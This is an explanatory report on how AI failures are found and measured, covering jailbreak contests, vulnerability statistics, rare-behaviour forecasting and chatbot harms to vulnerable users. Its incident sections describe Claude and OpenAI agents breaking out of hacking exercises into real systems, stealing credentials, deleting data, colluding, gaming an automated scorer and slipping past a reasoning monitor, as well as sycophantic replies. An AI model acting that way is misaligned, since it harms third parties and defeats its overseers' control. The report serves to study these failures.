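In a prize competition, organisers can choose the failures they want and pay for many examples of each. Gray Swan, an AI security company, uses public competitions to collect attacks for its own tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 since September 2024, with more than $1 million in prizes. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company relaunched its contest platform in October with $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaking leading models.

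In a contest that ran from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They made 157,308 successful attacks, a success rate of 2.8 percent per attempt. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successful attacks each. Attacks collected from such a contest therefore reflect the methods of a fairly small group, and perhaps mostly those of its most prolific members.

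An automated grader usually decides which entries are accepted. In one Gray Swan contest, the grader checked each entry against criteria for the behaviour in question and immediately accepted or rejected it, and participants could appeal to staff. Automated grading makes it possible to judge so many entries, but it also means that a participant who happens to find a harm nobody wrote criteria for can't submit it.

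Governments and developers are involved in some contests. Gray Swan (2025) announced that the British and American government AI safety institutes would jointly judge a challenge on AI agents with a prize pool of $170,000. Its supporters included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Changing the prizes can change what people look for. In its agent red-teaming contest, Gray Swan set aside $10,000 for over-refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request. The 20 people with the most valid and distinct examples would each receive $500. Users run into this failure without trying, but participants in an ordinary jailbreak contest have no reason to report it. The ten participants with the most breaks overall could also get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the British institute. That prize encourages people to look for easy breaks, since the time needed for one difficult attack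 could go to several simple ones.

Gray Swan's researchers also write benchmarks, which cover some subjects that bounties neglect. One measures sycophancy, and another measures dark patterns, which are ways of manipulating users. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a Google model released in November, scored 17.0 percent for sycophancy and 30.7 percent for dark patterns (lower is better). Such tests can detect behaviour that might encourage dependence, but not whether any user became dependent.

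### The case for narrow rules

Companies have good reasons for limiting what they pay for. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it said that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program", as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish security loopholes, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often part of a useful feature that the company would rather protect than switch off.

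A reproducible attack also lets engineers check their repair. An attack that works half the time has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing ten times in a row if the repair did nothing. For an attack that works once in 100 attempts, engineers would need about 690 failures in a row to be equally confident that the repair helped. A company that accepted every unreliable attack would often be unable to tell whether its repairs had worked.

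Paying for looser reports could also attract bad ones. Anyone can write a moving account of dependence on a chatbot, or ask another chatbot to write it, and the company could not quickly verify it. Anthropic already reserves the right to close AI-written reports that are false positives or merely theoretical.

Specialisation also makes sense because few people can judge whether an answer would help someone make a biological weapon, and no company should wait for ordinary use to reveal the problem. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the American standards agency NIST, calls such contests "a unique way to assess" how systems hold up under attack, something a survey of satisfied users would not measure.

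The argument is weaker as a defence of the whole system, because it depends on someone else looking for the failures that bounties exclude. Academics mostly lack the data, and the red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed seldom studied users. An unpaid reporting address helps only if people use it and the company acts on their reports. Neither Anthropic's policy nor Microsoft's commits the company to publishing how many such reports it receives.

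Legal protection for outsiders is similarly limited. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who follow its bounty policy in good faith, and says it supports their right to publish. But it asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation. The delay gives the company time to protect users from an attack on its code. That reason is weaker when the flaw is that a model flatters lonely people, since users might protect themselves better if they knew about it.

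Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders data instead of prizes. Developers of high-risk applications would provide privacy-protected logs through a secure connection. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. In return, companies would get some protection from liability, as banks do when they report suspicious transactions. With these logs, a researcher could look for users whose conversations grow longer and more frequent over several months, which a bounty hunter could not demonstrate in an afternoon. The researcher would still need to ask those users whether they had become dependent or simply found the chatbot useful.

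## What happens after a failure is found

Once testers report a failure, the developer can fix it before releasing the system, fix it afterwards or leave it unfixed. An unfixed failure may never hurt anyone, or it may hurt someone years later. Incident databases record only harm that occurred, so they don't distinguish a flaw that was repaired in time from one that was harmless.

### How a good fix hides its value

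Suppose testers find 100 failure modes in a new chatbot, and ten of them would each cause one recorded incident if left unfixed. A developer who judges the dangers well fixes nine of those ten before release, so one incident occurs. Another developer fixes half of the 100 at random, so about five occur. A researcher who later checks the testers' findings against an incident database will find 1 percent of them there for the first developer and about 5 percent for the second. By that measure the first developer's testers look less useful, although their work prevented nine incidents and the other team's prevented about five.

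When a developer fixes a failure after release, the database includes only the incidents that happened before the fix. If a failure causes two incidents a month and the developer takes three months to repair it, the database will hold six incidents. A slower repair would lead to more incidents and make the testers' original warning look more important.

A fix, which the simple model treats as a single event with probability f, requires engineers to write a repair that works, the vendor to release it, and users to install it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, but people who have downloaded an open model can keep using the flawed version.

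Repairs can also be incomplete. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, who work for the password-manager company 1Password, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex software flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without damaging the rest of the program, and few repairs passed. The models often blocked some ways to exploit a flaw but missed others, or added checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The researchers chose difficult flaws, so the models might do better on ordinary ones.

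### Published flaws and known attacks

Software security has better figures on these outcomes than AI does. Most publicly known flaws get an identifier in a shared list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and several organisations track which ones attackers use. In November, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the list had gained more than 100,000 entries that year.

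VulnCheck, a security company, keeps its own list of flaws for which there is evidence of real attacks. It added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published in the same six months, according to its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

The two counts cover different flaws, so their ratio is not the share of flaws that attackers exploit. Of the 495 exploited flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year before evidence of an attack appeared, and attackers may yet use many of the flaws published in 2026. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives a share for a single year's flaws, 422 out of more than 40,000. That share will also rise as attackers exploit more of those flaws.

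The 1.4 percent is down from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023, though attackers have not become less active. In early 2026, newly exploited flaws rose by 10 percent from the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45 percent.

VulnCheck's figures also show that publication alone is a poor predictor of attacks, since attackers used only about 1 percent of published flaws. But 379 of the 495 flaws they did use, or 77 percent, were published before the first evidence of an attack.

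However, the warnings also contribute to the attacks. Google's threat researchers attribute the growth in exploitation in 2026 mainly to flaws that vendors had already announced and patched (reported in Greig, 2026). They think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch, identify the flaw, and attack whoever has not updated.

The same analysis counted only 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year. Google's researchers included only flaws that became public in that period, but this can't explain the whole difference, because VulnCheck found evidence of attacks within about a month of publication for 191 flaws in six months. The number of published flaws judged to matter evidently depends on who is watching for attacks.

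### Deciding what to repair first

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a public catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities since 2021. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy, such as an update. Federal civilian agencies must deal with listed flaws by a deadline, and many companies follow the list voluntarily. According to VulnCheck, current US government guidance recommends repairing the most urgent flaws within as little as three days.

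The catalogue can confirm that a flaw is dangerous only after attackers have used it against someone, and it is far from complete. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines on the internet to record attacks. In the first half of 2026, it saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws it counted as exploited, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. VulnCheck sells this kind of data, so it has a reason to emphasize the gap, but attacks on its own machines are hard to dispute.

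The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes a score each day for every flaw on the CVE list. A statistical model produces the score from features such as the vendor, the flaw's age and type, and whether anyone has published working attack code. If 1,000 flaws each score 0.02 and the scores are accurate, attackers will try to exploit about 20 of them within a month. A security team can combine the score with a separate severity rating and its own knowledge of which machines outsiders can reach.

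EPSS learns from attacks that sensors have detected, so a flaw that spies use quietly against a few targets may keep a low score. It is especially useful here because it predicts attempts. An attempt against a repaired machine still counts even though it does no damage, so repairs don't erase the evidence that attackers were interested. For a jailbreak, the equivalent would be a count of blocked attempts, which the developer would have to supply.

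### The backlog in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in widely used software with its Mythos models. It reports flaws in open-source programs to their maintainers, the people who look after the code, and tracks the results in public. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures on its dashboard for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
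| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The reported findings include 3,225 that went directly to maintainers without the outside review, so some of them may be false alarms.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, based on the dashboard's ledger of individual findings. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the reported flaws, compared with 12 percent by Anthropic's count.

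In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) attributes the difference between the two counts to their definitions. Anthropic's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report, while the count of 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. Neither includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products, a form of prevention that leaves no public record.

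Even by Anthropic's figures, most reported flaws remain open. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained 15 fixes while the number of candidates grew by almost 12,000. Anthropic responds that patches take a long time to create. Checking candidates is also slow. By early October, the company's staff and contractors had reviewed only about 6,000 of some 29,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

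False alarms make the queue longer. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. If maintainers can repair 100 flaws a month, sending them 1,000 reports instead of 200 lowers the share they fix. It may also lower the number they fix, because they spend more time working out which reports are worth reading.

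Few of these flaws have led to known attacks. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used two of them, or 0.45 percent. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated.

The 1.4 percent figure is not a fair comparison for new flaws, though. Of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in the first half of 2026, attackers used about 200, or about 0.6 percent, within a month of publication. At that rate, 442 flaws would produce two or three cases. Anthropic also withholds the details of a reported flaw until a disclosure window closes, so attackers can't simply copy from the ledger. The flaws it found may be no more dangerous than others, but two attacks in seven months don't show that they are less dangerous.

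### Telling prevention from irrelevance

Suppose the developers of a programming language that many websites use release an emergency fix for a critical flaw, and five days later nobody has reported mass attacks. Website owners might have prevented attacks by installing the fix quickly, or attackers might not have been interested in the flaw.

Deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, like those VulnCheck runs, would help settle the question. A successful attack on a decoy would show that at least some attackers are trying to exploit the flaw and that it works against servers without the fix.

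Unfixed systems like these decoys can show roughly how many break-ins a fix prevented. Suppose attackers break into 30 of 100 decoys in a week, and the owners of 8,000 out of 10,000 real servers installed the fix before the attacks began. If attackers chose their targets blindly, they would break into about 600 of the 2,000 unfixed servers, and the fix would have protected about 2,400 of the other 8,000. A finding that never led to a break-in on any decoy would look much less important. Decoys work for attackers who scan the whole internet, but a spy who wants one ministry's files will not attack them.

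Organisations install the same fix at different times, which allows another comparison. If break-ins through the flaw stop at organisations that have updated but continue at those that haven't, the fix is probably responsible. Comparing counts of all break-ins would be misleading, because organisations that are slow to update are likely to be careless in other ways. Investigators would have to count only the break-ins through that flaw, or compare each organisation before and after its own update.

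A developer can also create the comparison deliberately by staggering a release. It could give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its accounts a month before the rest. If fraud falls only in the protected half, the safeguard works. If fraud is equally rare in both halves, the threat may have been small. Attackers who notice can keep opening accounts until they get one without the safeguard, and the difference between the halves would then overstate how much the safeguard reduced total fraud.

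No responsible company would run this experiment on requests for help making biological weapons. The results would not be very informative either, because successful misuse is so rare that both halves would probably show none. For such dangers, the best available evidence is a record of blocked attempts and a test of what happens without the safeguard. Several developers ran such a test by accident in 2026.

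### Tests that entered real systems

Developers test how well their models can hack by giving them capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. They usually switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using the model for attacks. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. It found these cases by searching 141,006 test runs. In August it found a set of runs that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January.

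All four happened in exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In its September assessment, Anthropic described what followed:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the main public repository for the Python language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
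- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into a third party's system, then stopped when it established that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but placed more of the blame on the models after re-running parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In an incident database that allowed only one cause per case, the same event might have been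 filed under a faulty test environment in July and a faulty model in September.

The incident at OpenAI was much larger. In July, the company was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack largely to exercises that were accidentally impossible to solve. Agents that could not solve them looked for ways to trick the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

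Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from another research group spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the smaller details are less certain than the cause and the scale. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that, according to OpenAI, its models gained access to a limited amount of private data.

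A configuration error can't explain every case. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in 122 test runs and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The actions were aimed at real people and organisations, but they failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes. Agents also probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

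More cases surfaced once people looked for them. Willison noted in October that the Wikimedia Foundation had checked its own sites after the news about OpenAI's agents and found that some of the agents had edited its wikis. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the public has learned of such incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, victims and government testers. A jump in recorded cases in the second half of 2026 would therefore be partly due to people looking for them.

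### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

These exercises show what the models did without the safeguards that customers' accounts have, which is close to an experiment no company would run on purpose. Anthropic replayed its first three incidents through several of those safeguards. The filters that block cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5 flagged more than 40 percent of the model's turns in every session. One flag is enough to end a session, so the filters would have ended all of them.

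A separate filter for coding agents would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's. A monitor that reviewed actions afterward did worst on Mythos 5, flagging about 1 percent of its actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when that reasoning was removed.

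If the filters work as well in ordinary use as they did in the replay, a customer who gave Claude the same task would cause no incident, and the field record would suggest that the failure does not exist. That would not mean the filters are unnecessary. But the replay can't show how often customers would create these conditions. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

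Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls would have prevented many of the incidents. OpenAI told them that it had lacked sufficient controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected. Cybersecurity Dive reported that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised to restrict internet access, isolate its agents better and invest in monitoring their reasoning.

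### What earlier tests had shown

Anthropic regards the 2026 incidents as more severe cases of two known problems, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. In earlier tests, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a business simulation, although it had previously described the practice as unethical. An earlier Mythos model had searched a computer's running processes for users' passwords.

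The tests missed the circumstances and severity of the failure. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A list of known failure modes would have included this one, but it would not have led anyone to check a particular contractor's network settings.

Anthropic had also seen a small warning about Mythos 5 and left it unresolved. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that rewarded it for giving up when a task was impossible and one without. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, which look for behaviour that the developers don't want, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks the omission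 probably contributed to the model's behaviour. But treating every difference of that size as a warning would have raised many false alarms.

After the incidents, Anthropic simulated them to see which models would repeat the behaviour. The table lists the results next to the four incidents Anthropic disclosed. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running code.

| Claude model | Seriously harmful act in hacking exercise | Tried to leave its sandbox | Among the four incidents |
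|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Yes (early version) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | No |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | No |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | No |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | No |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | No |

The hacking exercise correctly identifies Mythos 5, although Anthropic designed it with that model's incident in mind. The other models' scores are a poor guide to which of them appeared in real incidents. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company but scored lower than Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, which did not appear in any of the four incidents. A fair comparison would also have to account for how many exercises each model ran with a live connection.

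The rates in the simulation were much higher than in the original tests. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while Mythos 5 did something seriously harmful in 82 percent of the simulated runs. An automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour in the simulation, and most of the original runs probably never offered the same opportunity. In the terms of the simple model, q was much larger than t. The models were also right, in the simulation, whenever they wrote that nothing around them was real.

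Laboratory work on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, came closer to predicting the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models in the table attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38 percent of runs. This supports the idea that cheating in training can lead to worse behavior. However, a company that had tested only its ordinary models would have found no attacks.

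OpenAI had milder cases of its own before July. Fried and Sabin report that in October and January, its models uploaded data and an image to public file-sharing sites without asking the user. OpenAI disclosed these cases only in September, so outside researchers could not have used them as a warning.

Not all of this shows that laboratory findings predict harm to ordinary users. The testers had told the models to hack and removed their safeguards, and some had set them impossible tasks for hours. For the most part, findings from one set of tests predicted the results of another set that happened to be connected to the outside world. The tests still had real victims, and anyone adding up the benefits of testing has to subtract that harm.

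### How long a finding can lie idle

It can take years to tell whether a finding is an early warning or will never matter. Among the 495 exploited software flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in early 2026, the median time from publication to evidence of an attack was 80 days, but for 55 of them (11 percent) it was more than four years. Someone judging the flaws two years after publication would have wrongly classed many of those 55 as harmless.

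The record for AI is shorter and less complete. Suppose developers leave 50 jailbreaks open for a year and none leads to a recorded harm. Each jailbreak could still have about a 6 percent chance of leading to harm per year, because at that rate there is about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the 50 would do so. Over five years at that rate, about a quarter of them would lead to harm. Even this calculation assumes that the record includes every case of harm.

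AI models also go out of use faster than most software, so a string of characters that confuses only one model may do no damage before the developer withdraws that model. But a behavior that recurs from one model to the next, such as cheating when a task is impossible, can go unfixed for years and do more damage as models become more capable.

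## Why some failures appear only with mass use

Testers also miss failures because tests don't reproduce all the conditions of mass use. A popular chatbot receives far more questions than any tester could send. Some people use it every day for months, and some of them are in a state of mind that no tester shares. AI systems also affect people who never use them, for example when schools and police forces act on what the systems report.

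### What a clean test result leaves open

Suppose testers send a chatbot 1,000 questions and get no dangerous answer. If each question has a chance p of producing one, n questions produce none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the highest rate that a clean result leaves open is the one at which this probability is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n·log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

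p ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. At any higher rate, the testers would have had a better than 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. A rate of 0.3 percent would mean 3 million dangerous answers in a billion questions. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 1,000 tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need 3 million tests without a failure.

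The limit holds only for questions like the ones tested, and only if the grader recognises every dangerous answer.

### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the variation in a model's answers to the same question to get more information from a small test. For each query they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The method then has four steps:

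1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Riskier queries have higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
4. Extend the line to a larger number of queries, n. The riskiest of them should be at about the point where S is 1/n, so its score is Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a. Converting back gives p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

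The straight line is an assumption. In extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, the top end of most distributions takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the line is approximately straight.

If the trend is a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the probability that the riskiest query works. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries works once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶) and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with the next tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will work about once in 460 attempts.

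| Number of queries | Riskiest query works about once in | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 attempts | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10,000 attempts | Measured |
| 10,000 | 464 attempts | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 60 attempts | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure. But 100,000 such queries would probably include one that a patient attacker could exploit within an hour.

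A failure can also become likely across many queries that each carry little risk. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent, although none of them would look dangerous alone.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more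 dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a developer can calculate from the model's internal values with little computation, but a real answer could give the same instructions in other words. For a more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries. In that trial, the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the riskiest query would work in more than half of attempts.

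The researchers also tried the method on uses that involve no attacker. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions of the kind a business might give a model, for example to act as a health assistant, and checked whether any made the model choose a harmful option, such as gaining power, in multiple-choice questions. The forecast for the worst set was off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points where no set in the small test had yet made the model favour the harmful option, which is when a developer would need a forecast.

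The forecasting method used by Jones and colleagues can predict behaviour over up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested, but popular models answer billions of queries a day. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same source as real ones, but attackers change their queries when the old ones stop working. Above all, researchers have to identify a behaviour before they can estimate its probability. Jones and colleagues could estimate how likely a model was to help with chemical weapons because they knew to look for it.

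### The update OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began to withdraw it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release:

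- Its fixed test sets generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.
- Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
- In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

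OpenAI had to choose between the users' approval and its testers' unease. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial could not have shown whether the model was too sycophantic, because it measured approval and people often approve of flattery. A trial with 100 times as many users would have measured approval more precisely, but the result would still have favoured the release. Training had the same weakness, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

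In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That explains only part of the failure, because OpenAI could see that something was wrong by Sunday, two days after the rollout finished. A few hundred prompts in which a user describes a bad plan and asks for an opinion would probably have revealed the flattery before release. OpenAI already had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

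It is much harder to test how this agreement affects a person who gets it every day for months. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the faulty version was fully available for only a few days.

### Months of conversation

Safety tests usually score one reply at a time. Jiao and colleagues point out that weeks of messages from a companion app can create dependence even if no single message breaks a rule. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose judging the whole interaction instead. Their argument draws on existing research and adds no new data.

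Most tests of longer conversations are still short. The benchmark in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) has 16 cases of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user becomes more and more delusional. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 30 invented personas and conversations of 16 turns. Someone who sends a chatbot 50 messages a day would exceed both lengths in less than a day.

Conversation length seems to matter. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected real chat histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm, and extracted passages of up to 20 messages. They gave newer models each passage up to one of the user's messages, and had another model judge the reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time. This rose to 41.1 percent when the models were also given 350 more messages of earlier conversation.

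Moore and colleagues tested whether a long history has this effect only because it contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. They used GPT-5.4 and similar models, and separated the effect of the history's length from that of the chatbot's earlier behaviour in it. An extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount.

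The study can't show whether the newer models would have led these people into delusion. The judge scored each new reply, which was then discarded, and the next test returned to the original conversation, so the models were responding to a history that an older chatbot had helped create. The judge's scores also matched human labels only about 78 percent of the time.

Replaying old conversations can make a model look better than it was in use. Moore and colleagues tested for delusion-related behaviour in selected passages from such conversations. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and 86 percent of all the originals showed the behaviour. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same passages, the rate was 50 percent. They had expected a drop, because they had picked the passages for their harmful replies and a model's second attempt is often milder. But the replay also lacked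 ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and its hidden instructions, which may have made the original replies worse.

### The Character.AI case

In 2024, the press reported that a 14-year-old boy who had spent months talking to character chatbots on Character.AI had died by suicide. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) summarised her complaint when it ruled on whether the case could go ahead, and it assumed her allegations were true only for that decision.

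According to the complaint, the boy began using the app in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family, left his basketball team and did worse at school. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and suspected social media. He died in February 2024, about ten months after he started using it.

The court let most of the claims proceed but never decided whether they were true. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this and several similar cases, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), the mother dropped the case for good on October 15, and no court had yet held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Character.AI had declared bankruptcy that week (Harrison Dupré,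 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

The boy's death and his use of the app are matters of public record, but the claim that the app caused his death is still an allegation. Jiao and colleagues classed the case as overreliance or misleading humanlike design, though they relied on press coverage and had no evidence beyond what the court had.

They also argue that checks on individual replies could not have caught this failure. That may be true of the alleged dependence, but the complaint also quotes romantic exchanges between the boy and several characters. A tester with an account registered to a 14-year-old could have found such exchanges in one sitting. The complaint also says that until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over, and anyone could have questioned that rating without a long study. In October 2025,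 the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats.

### Users in crisis

The same reply can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. If a user writes that a spacecraft is following him, a chatbot that plays along may please a novelist but frighten someone who believes it. Moore and colleagues found that one model, Qwen3.5, often justified harmful replies in its written reasoning by treating a delusional conversation as fiction or roleplay.

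In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the shares of users who might be especially vulnerable, shown in the table. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so these shares can be converted into numbers of people.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
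|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and just under 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

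The estimates are also sensitive to false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose only 0.02 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of everyone else, it will flag about 0.07 percent of users, nearly three quarters of them wrongly. An uncorrected count of 560,000 users could then mean that only 160,000 show these signs. But the detector also misses anyone in crisis who never mentions it to ChatGPT.

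None of these figures shows that ChatGPT caused a crisis. Many people have psychotic symptoms or suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and some may turn to one because they are already in distress. ChatGPT may have helped in some of these conversations. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or who used versions that respond differently. Still, even a small effect would matter at this scale. If ChatGPT made things worse for one in 100 of the 560,000, that would be 5,600 people in a week.

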